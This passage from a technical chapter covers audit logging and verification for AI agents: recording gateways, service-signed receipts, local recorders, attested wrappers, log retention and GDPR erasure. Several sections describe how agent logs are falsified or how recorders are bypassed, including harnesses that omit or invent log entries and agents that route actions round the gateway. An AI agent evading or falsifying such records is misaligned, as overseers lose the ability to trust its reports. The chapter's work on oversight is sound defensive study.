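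Proving a breach is easier than proving that there were none. A single email that the agent sent without a grant disproves the firm's claim, if the server's log of grants is complete. In one of the chapter's cases, the agent logged only that a user had clicked "confirm" in its chat window, and the server held no grant. In another, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so the missing grant didn't prove a breach. Confirming the claim would require accounting for every email sent in March.

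The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent parties record accurately. Ruling out invented actions is generous, since a buyer whose agent ordered without permission might well invent an approval. Allowing for invented actions would only add possible histories, so the argument about omissions would still hold.

### A gateway that records all traffic

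A gateway sits between the agent and the outside world and keeps its own record. An auditor compares that record with the agent's log to find actions missing from the log, as well as logged actions that the gateway didn't record and that may never have happened.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how to detect unrecorded actions by coding agents. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, usually writes the agent's log, and it was the only writer in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined. They kept a second record outside the harness, covering its messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed.

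They then made one harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but comparing them with the outside record showed that each one was false.

The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. When the model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This unintentionally left tool calls out of the logs in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete.

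In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before the logs existed. The rules caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, using only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. A company that sets up such a comparison should expect to spend some time working out the exceptions.

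A gateway adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a gateway that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of it. For the purchasing agent's 100,000 daily entries, the delay would total about 14 minutes, spread over the day.

In the email case, another team at the same firm runs the gateway. That is good enough for the firm's own auditor, but if the buyer ran a similar gateway, the seller would have to trust the buyer.

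Dai and colleagues also assumed an honest operator, but they found a way to check its record against the copies of calls that the model provider keeps. They retrieved all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their record byte for byte. This could help the seller, because the purchasing agent has to read the manager's approval before it orders. If the provider still has that call, its copy shows what the buyer's software sent the agent, but not whether it was true.

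### Traffic that goes round the gateway

Dai and colleagues prevented bypasses by running each agent in an isolated network whose only exit was the recording gateway. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Bypasses are harder to prevent in an ordinary company, where the agent may have access to several machines and the manager can communicate by phone.

Theodoro's paper suggests a way to estimate how many actions were never recorded. Suppose one log lists 900 of a day's actions and another lists 800, with 720 in both. The second log recorded 80% of the actions in the first. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, its 800 entries imply a total of 1,000. Together the logs list 980 different actions, so about 20 are in neither. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones they catch again.

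In a live test with failing logging software, Theodoro's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. If those count as failures, the result no longer shows that the method meets its 90% target. The method depended on a record of the system's final state, such as which files had changed, and without that record the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

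The estimate assumes that the logs don't tend to miss the same kinds of action. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the losses by a fifth for actions that one log couldn't record, and the interval then contained the true value only 18.7% of the time, though it was hardly any wider. A buyer who leaves out its most awkward actions creates this kind of bias. The method also gives only the number of missing actions, so it suits an auditor who suspects faulty software better than a seller looking for one particular approval.

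### Receipts from the service that was called

The service at the other end of a call also knows that the call happened. *Notarized Agents* describes Sello, a protocol in which each service signs a receipt for what it observed. (A custodian's receipt, by contrast, shows only that a log accepted an entry.) Sello assumes that an agent's owner may distrust the company running the agent. The owner's public encryption key is part of the signed access token that the agent shows to every service. A service that receives a call does the following:

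1. Check the token's signature and take the owner's key from it.
2. Carry out the request, or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the response, the outcome and the time.
4. Encrypt the receipt with the owner's key, so that only the owner can read it.
5. Sign the encrypted receipt and publish it in a transparency log whose checkpoints witnesses cosign.

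The owner later hashes the token and queries the log for every receipt labelled with that hash. The owner checks each receipt's inclusion proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the receipt. The company running the agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key, and it can't substitute its own encryption key because that would invalidate the token's signature.

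On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These times leave out the network, because the test used a simulated log on the same machine. A receipt is 467 bytes, so 100,000 of them take up about 47 megabytes. The owner could check them all in about 32 seconds.

The burden of issuing receipts falls on the services, which gain little in return. *Notarized Agents* reports that no services currently issue them. It suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could pay only the services that issue them.

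A service that issues receipts can still collude with the company running the agent, by signing a false receipt or leaving one out. If an action involves several services, the owner can compare their receipts, but an order for parts may involve only one. An agent that calls only services that don't issue receipts also looks the same as an idle agent. The paper sketches a remedy: chosen services send a regular signal while the agent is working, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, though the company running the agent could block those signals too.

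The label on each receipt also creates a privacy problem. Anyone who has the token can compute its hash and find all the matching receipts. They can't read the contents, but they can see which service signed each one. If the purchasing agent showed the same token to every supplier, any of them could find out which competitors the agent deals with and how often. The buyer should use a separate token for each supplier.

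### What a receipt does for the seller

In the disputed order, the seller is the service, so it signs the receipt itself. A court will be wary of a document that the seller wrote in its own favour. The log's date helps by showing that the seller didn't invent the order after the price collapsed, but both sides agree that the agent placed the order. They disagree about the approval, which the seller never saw.

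The seller needs to receive the approval with the order. For example, the buyer's approval software could issue a signed grant that names the seller, the part and the sum of 40,000 euros, and the agent could attach it to the order.

| What the seller has | What it shows | What the buyer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own receipt, dated by the log | The seller had recorded an order by Monday | The agent acted without approval |
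| The order, signed with the agent's key | The buyer's agent sent this order | The agent acted without approval |
| The order with the signed grant, and a receipt dated by the log | The buyer's software had approved 40,000 euros by Monday | Somebody misused the manager's account, or the software made a mistake |

When the buyer produces its seven-entry log, the seller shows the order with the grant. The hash of that message matches the one in Monday's receipt, so the seller had the grant before there was anything to dispute. The grant is the main evidence that the buyer's log omits an approval the buyer's own software signed. The receipt mainly rules out the claim that somebody forged the grant later with a stolen key.

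Sello encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner, here the buyer, who has no reason to decrypt it for the court. The seller should therefore keep the receipt's text and the random key it used for the encryption. Anyone can then use them to repeat the encryption and check that the result matches the published receipt.

### Recorders inside the machine

A recorder on the agent's own computer doesn't depend on other companies. *Right to History* describes PunkGo, a recorder for people who run agents on their own hardware. It is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system, although the paper calls it a kernel. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each one against the agent's permissions, adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt showing that it logged the action. PunkGo can also hold an action until a human approves it, and it logs both the request and the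 answer.

On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. At that rate, the purchasing agent's daily entries would take a little over four minutes to record. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to produce. The developer gave up on a test with 100,000 entries because the software reloads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. That can be fixed, but for now the purchasing agent would run into the problem on its first day.

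The paper's completeness guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. The agent carries out commands itself and then reports the results to PunkGo, which checks the format of each report but not whether it is true. An agent that places an order without reporting it leaves no entry. Refused actions leave no entry either, though an investigator would probably want to see those most. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo logged the 15 that the agent was allowed to take and recorded nothing about the five forbidden attempts.

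PunkGo also does not protect against someone with full administrator rights, which the buyer has on its own machines. The paper leaves this to future work with protected hardware.

Such hardware, which Microsoft's CCF also uses, can prove which program it is running. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this remote attestation, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies it to an open-source wrapper around an agent. All the agent's inputs and outputs go through the wrapper, and its tool calls can too. With each response, the user gets a hardware-signed statement that identifies the wrapper's code and contains a hash of the response.

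A similar wrapper could record the manager's approval before it releases the order. The buyer couldn't secretly remove the recording step, because the attestation would then show different code. The seller would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the wrapper, instead of the buyer's IT department.

But attestation covers only what happens inside the protected area. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. The buyer could also run a second agent on an ordinary machine, or the manager could approve an order by phone. The seller can protect its own deals by accepting only orders that come with an attestation from the agreed wrapper, but an auditor who wants to know about all the buyer's deals can't impose that rule on every supplier.

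### Grading the evidence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first is based on who controls the auditor. The second is based on how much an AI auditor has in common with the agent it checks, because two agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things. The third is based on how hard the evidence is to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

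| Evidence grade | Kind of evidence | Who could falsify it undetected | In the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent | The agent's summary of the deal |
| 1 | Ordinary logs | The company that controls the logs | The buyer's own log |
| 2 | Signed records in a witnessed log | Anyone who can fabricate records before they enter the log | Entries under a cosigned checkpoint |
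| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection | Entries from an attested wrapper |

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent itself had missed. They multiply the chance that the auditor reports what it finds, the chance that its AI notices the fault, and a factor that is 1 if the evidence could reveal the fault and 0 if it could not. They chose these values themselves, and say so. For example, they assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and that an auditing agent from the same model family shares 90% of its misses with the agent it audits. The auditing agent then notices only 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, so the team reports 5.9% of all the faults that agent missed. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

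A witnessed log helps most when somebody rewrites the records afterwards. In the model, an outside firm paid by the audited company never catches a rewrite from ordinary logs, but catches and reports 90% of rewrites if the log has witnesses. This follows from the model's assumptions that every rewrite of a witnessed log is detectable and that such a firm reports 90% of what it finds. If the firm's AI comes from the same model family as the agent, it catches only 8.9% of other faults, such as a duplicate invoice, and better records don't help it catch more of them.

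The model doesn't include omissions. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat what a record covers as a separate question from who could have altered it. In their example, a company that records hashes of public web content had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hashes were correct, but only for the part that the software had read.

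They therefore ask that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. For example, the buyer might state that its record covers "all approvals above the agent's spending limit, except those given by phone". A seller who reads this before the first order knows which approvals could be missing from the record, and can refuse to ship orders approved only by phone.

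## Who keeps the records available, and can anything in them be erased?

Suppose that on the day of the order, the buyer's software recorded the manager's approval, witnesses cosigned the checkpoint, and the root went onto a blockchain. Eight months later, the seller asks for entry 6, and the buyer replies that the file is gone.

If the seller kept the inclusion proof, it can still show that the log had a sixth entry on Monday and that no other text will match that entry's hash, but it can't show what the manager decided. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the operator and its trading partners or regulator need a separate arrangement to keep the payload, the proof and any decryption key available.

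Occasionally the seller could recover the approval by guessing. If it knows the exact format of the entry, the manager's name and the details of the order, the only unknowns may be the decision and the time. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so with two possible decisions there are 172.8 million possible entries, and a laptop can hash them all in a few minutes. But anyone else with the hash could use the same method to recover an entry that the buyer wants to keep secret or has to erase. A well-designed log therefore makes guessing impossible, so somebody has to keep a copy of the entry.

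### Copies the buyer can't withhold

| Remedy | If the buyer's disk fails | If the buyer withholds entry 6 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller keeps a copy | The seller has it | The seller produces it | Covers only the seller's own deals |
| A mirror keeps the encrypted log | The mirror has it | The buyer can still withhold the key | Protects only against accidents |
| An escrow agent keeps the log and the keys | The escrow agent has it | The escrow agent releases it | Somebody has to check that the deposit is complete |
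| A contract or law requires the buyer to produce it | Nobody has it | A court can order or penalise the buyer | Works only after the fact |

The members of a consensus group already hold full copies, but most companies won't form such a group for the sake of a backup.

A copy with the seller is the simplest remedy, and encryption needn't prevent it. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for every entry in two steps, using HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys:

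batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

Before the seller ships the parts, the buyer can send it the encrypted entry 6 and the key to that entry. The seller decrypts the approval, hashes it and compares the hash with the log. It can't work out the key to any other entry, so it learns nothing about its competitors. An auditor could get the keys to three entries out of a thousand in the same way. But a court that orders the buyer to hand over a batch key can read the whole batch.

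Auditors who arrive later have no copy, so escrow suits them better. A notary or a bank would hold the encrypted log and the keys, and release entries under conditions the companies agree on in advance. The escrow agent should decrypt a few entries from time to time and check them against the log, because a dishonest buyer could deposit the wrong keys.

Without a copy, the seller depends on the courts. Many courts can order a party to produce a document and hold a refusal against that party, but it is hard to tell whether a missing file was lost or hidden. A US federal judge must find that a party meant to deprive the other side of lost electronic records before telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. The contract can avoid this argument by stating that the order counts as approved if the buyer can't produce a logged approval within, say, ten days.

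### The closure of Amazon's ledger database

The buyer might also lose the log if the company hosting it closes the service. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept an append-only, hash-chained journal of every change to a customer's data. A customer could save a digest, a short hash covering the whole ledger, and later request proof from QLDB that a record matched it. AWS published instructions for leaving the service in July 2024 and ended support on 31 July 2025. In the forum thread *Why has aws decided to abandon*, one customer complained that the time to migrate was very short after all the work of building applications on QLDB.

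AWS suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, a conventional database. Its post *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* calls immutability and cryptographic verifiability "unique to Amazon QLDB" and the reason customers use it. Vanhove (2024), of Microsoft, points out that the replacement has no cryptographic verification. Microsoft sells a competing ledger, but AWS's description implies the same thing.

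Customers kept their data if they moved it in time. The payments company Noah (2025) reports that it transferred millions of records without downtime and built its own audit trail. But customers lost the service that produced the proofs, along with a log that their own administrators couldn't edit.

They could also lose the ability to check old records while moving them. *Migrate an Amazon QLDB ledger to Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL* (AWS News Feed, 2024) recommended exporting the ledger, transforming the data and loading the result into the new database. The transformed rows are no longer the bytes that QLDB hashed, so they won't match the old hashes. A buyer who also kept the untouched journal could still recompute the chain and compare it with a digest the seller had saved. Any contract with a log host should therefore require a complete export in the original format, with all the proofs,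 before the service closes.

### One corrupted bit

In June 2021, Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log with more than 65 million entries, failed although nobody had closed or attacked it. The log belonged to the certificate authority DigiCert. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced the problem to one flipped bit in one hash.

Suppose a memory fault changes a single bit of h6 just before the buyer's software builds the tree. The approval on the disk is correct, but the tree contains the wrong hash for it, and witnesses cosign the root. The buyer can't find an entry that produces the wrong hash, and it can't correct the tree because the witnesses would refuse to sign a different root. The proofs for the other seven entries still work, since they use the same wrong hash. But an auditor who rebuilds the tree from all eight entries gets a different root, just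 as if somebody had tampered with the log.

Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors certificate logs, explained on a mailing list that Yeti 2022 could never again return entries matching its signed roots beyond that point. Nobody could check the receipt for the affected certificate either, because its correct hash wasn't in the tree.

Whether the operator can repair such a fault depends on when it happens. If the bit flips in the stored entry after the software has computed the hash, the tree is still right and the operator can correct the entry, as a participant in the GitHub discussion *Handing random bitflips* points out. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, Ayer similarly writes that a log can recover from returning wrong entries but must retire if it signs an inconsistent root.

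When damage to a log is repairable, a mirror helps. In March 2022 the operators of Oak 2022, a log run by Let's Encrypt, found 3,483 entries that seemed out of order. According to their incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), a comparison with Google's mirror showed that 370 were corrupted, and within half an hour they had the correct data for all of them. Anyone can check a copied entry against the signed root, so the operators didn't have to trust the mirror.

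When the Yeti 2022 log failed, Ayer wrote in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that the failure would not affect web users or website operators. Browsers require each certificate to have receipts from at least two logs, so that one log's failure doesn't disable millions of websites. Chrome also requires at least one receipt from a log that is in good standing when the browser checks, according to DeBlasio's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022). A certificate with a receipt from Yeti 2022 therefore kept working as long as another of its logs was in good standing.

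Websites can also send receipts separately with each connection, so they can replace receipts from a failed log without getting a new certificate. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) praises Cloudflare for doing this.

These precautions have been needed more than once. DeBlasio's notice retired two more Yeti logs after database failures that DigiCert couldn't repair, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the retirement of another.

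The buyer could follow the same rule by registering each large approval in two logs on separate machines. It should also rebuild the tree from the stored entries before it publishes a checkpoint, which would take a couple of seconds for a whole day's entries.

If a bit flips anyway, the seller and a court can, unlike a browser's automatic check, hash entry 6, flip each of the 256 bits of the result in turn, and see whether any version fits the inclusion proof. If one does, the entry is almost certainly genuine, because a rewritten entry's hash would differ from the original in about half its bits, and nobody knows how to find a rewrite whose hash differs in only one bit.

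### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The article lists required contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

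Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation using the system, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

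None of the three articles prescribes a cryptographic design, so an editable text file could satisfy them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of these articles but postponed them from 2 August 2026, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

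This gives the seller very little protection. An agent that orders parts probably isn't high-risk. Even if it were, the buyer could delete the approval after six months and still meet the Act's minimum, while the seller may have several years to sue. The contract should set a retention period at least as long as the time allowed for a claim.

US securities law is stricter about keeping the content. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how brokers preserve their records and for how long, which is six or three years depending on the record, according to Emirdag. Brokers long had to keep electronic records on write-once storage, but amendments that the SEC adopted in October 2022 let them use an audit trail instead. The trail must contain every change and deletion, its date and time and, where applicable, the person who made it. It must also allow the broker to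 recreate the original record.

A hash chain alone would fail this last requirement, because it can reveal a change but can't restore the old entry. The rule doesn't require a hash chain, so a broker who controls the whole system might be able to falsify the audit trail. The rule does require a backup or similar redundancy. The broker must also name a senior executive or an outside party who has access to the records and commits to giving them to regulators. Naming an outside party is close to escrow.

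### The right to erasure

Keeping more copies makes it harder to delete anything. Entry 6 contains the purchasing manager's name and a decision she made, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She can ask the buyer to erase them, for example when the buyer no longer needs them. Even if she never asks, the buyer must not keep them longer than necessary. A log that nobody can change seems to rule out erasing them.

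The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and says that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply. If a blockchain was designed without a way to delete data, complying might mean deleting the whole chain. The Board recommends keeping the data elsewhere and putting only something like a keyed hash or a cryptographic commitment on the chain.

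A hash can still count as personal data as long as someone can link it to a person. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that can't reasonably identify anyone from it. By that reasoning, the hash of entry 6 is personal data for the buyer, which has the payload, but perhaps not for a witness.

A buyer who wants the approval to disappear could use an erasure request as a pretext for deleting it. But the GDPR makes exceptions for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, or has a legal duty to keep. So an honest buyer can keep entry 6 until the time for a claim runs out. It should also log the date and reason for every erasure, so that people can notice if an approval was erased the week after the price collapsed.

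### Making a hash impossible to guess

Hashing alone doesn't protect short or predictable text. If an entry contains the hash of a staff member's email address and the buyer has 2,000 employees, an outsider can identify the address by hashing at most 2,000 candidates. Emirdag's profile has this weakness because the record keeps a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value when the buyer redacts a field. Anyone with access to the record can test likely names or account numbers against that hash.

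A **salted hash** is made by adding a random value, called the salt, to the text before hashing. If the salt is 16 secret random bytes, guessing the text from the hash is infeasible. The buyer stores the salt with the payload and gives both to anyone who needs to check the entry. To erase the entry, the buyer deletes both, and the remaining hash can't be linked to the manager.

A **keyed hash** uses one secret key for many entries. It always gives the same result for the same email address, so the buyer can find all of a manager's approvals without storing a salt for each one. But a verifier needs the key to check an entry, and can then use it to guess the email addresses in other entries.

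A **verifiable random function** (VRF) avoids this problem because only the holder of a private key can compute the result for an email address. The key holder can also produce a proof that the result is correct, which anyone can check with the public key. Valsorda's keyserver logs the VRF result instead of the address. A person who looks up an address gets the proof from the server and can then find the matching entries. They have to ask about each address separately, and the server can limit the number of requests.

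If someone leaves the service, Valsorda's server stops providing the proof for their address. Outsiders then can't tell whether that person ever used the service, unless they saved the result earlier. This is weaker than deleting a salt, because the operator still has the private key and could compute the result again. Destroying the key would prevent that, but the server could then no longer produce proofs for anyone else.

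Salted hashes are the better default for the purchasing agent. A VRF would let an auditor find every approval by one manager, but it always produces the same result for her, so outsiders who can read the log could also count her approvals.

### Destroying the key

The buyer can also encrypt each payload and erase it by destroying the key. This makes every copy of the encrypted payload unreadable, including those on mirrors and old backups that nobody can easily edit. The hashes in the log do not change, so the other entries still pass their checks.

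In the scheme by Bindschaedler and colleagues, deleting only the key for entry 6 doesn't erase the entry, because the buyer can derive that key again from the batch key. They therefore write that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch's key material. But the buyer can also derive the batch key again as long as it has the master secret. To erase one approval permanently, the buyer would have to put everything it wants to keep under new keys and then destroy the master secret.

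Giving each entry its own random key would be simpler. At 32 bytes each, the purchasing agent's keys would take up 3.2 megabytes a day, or about 1.2 gigabytes a year. The buyer could erase an entry by deleting its key and the key's backups.

In this scheme, destroying the key also leaves a hash of the unencrypted payload in the log. Someone who can guess the payload can use the hash to confirm the guess, even after the key is gone. A payload with eight detailed fields is harder to guess than an email address, but an insider may be able to reconstruct nearly all of an approval form. Adding a salt to every payload before hashing and encrypting it would solve this. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention rules.

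Emirdag leaves erasure to the custodian and doesn't define a method. Deleting the payload of entry 6 would leave the chain hashes intact, since they are in the header. But the buyer's signature covers both the payload and the header, so nobody could check it after the deletion. If the buyer signed a hash of the payload instead, as SCITT allows, the signature could still be checked.

None of these methods erases copies that other people have already decrypted. If the seller has the approval and its key, the buyer can't erase the seller's copy, but must tell the seller about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The seller may be entitled to keep its copy for a legal claim.

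### What still leaks

Each Flight Recorder entry leaves the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable even when every payload is encrypted. The headers in Emirdag's profile also show how busy an agent is. A competitor with access to them could see the purchasing agent's activity double before a product launch.

This information can also concern a person. If the buyer has only one purchasing manager, the approval times show when she works and when she is on holiday, even after the buyer has destroyed every key. Restricting access to the headers, as Emirdag proposes, works in a private log but not for anything on a public blockchain.

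The buyer could put the exact time and the tool's name in the encrypted payload and leave only the sequence number readable. An auditor could still check the order of the entries and ask for the key to any one of them, while an outsider would learn only how many there are. Regular checkpoints, like regular anchors, would hide when entries arrived within each interval, and dummy entries would hide the real number of entries.
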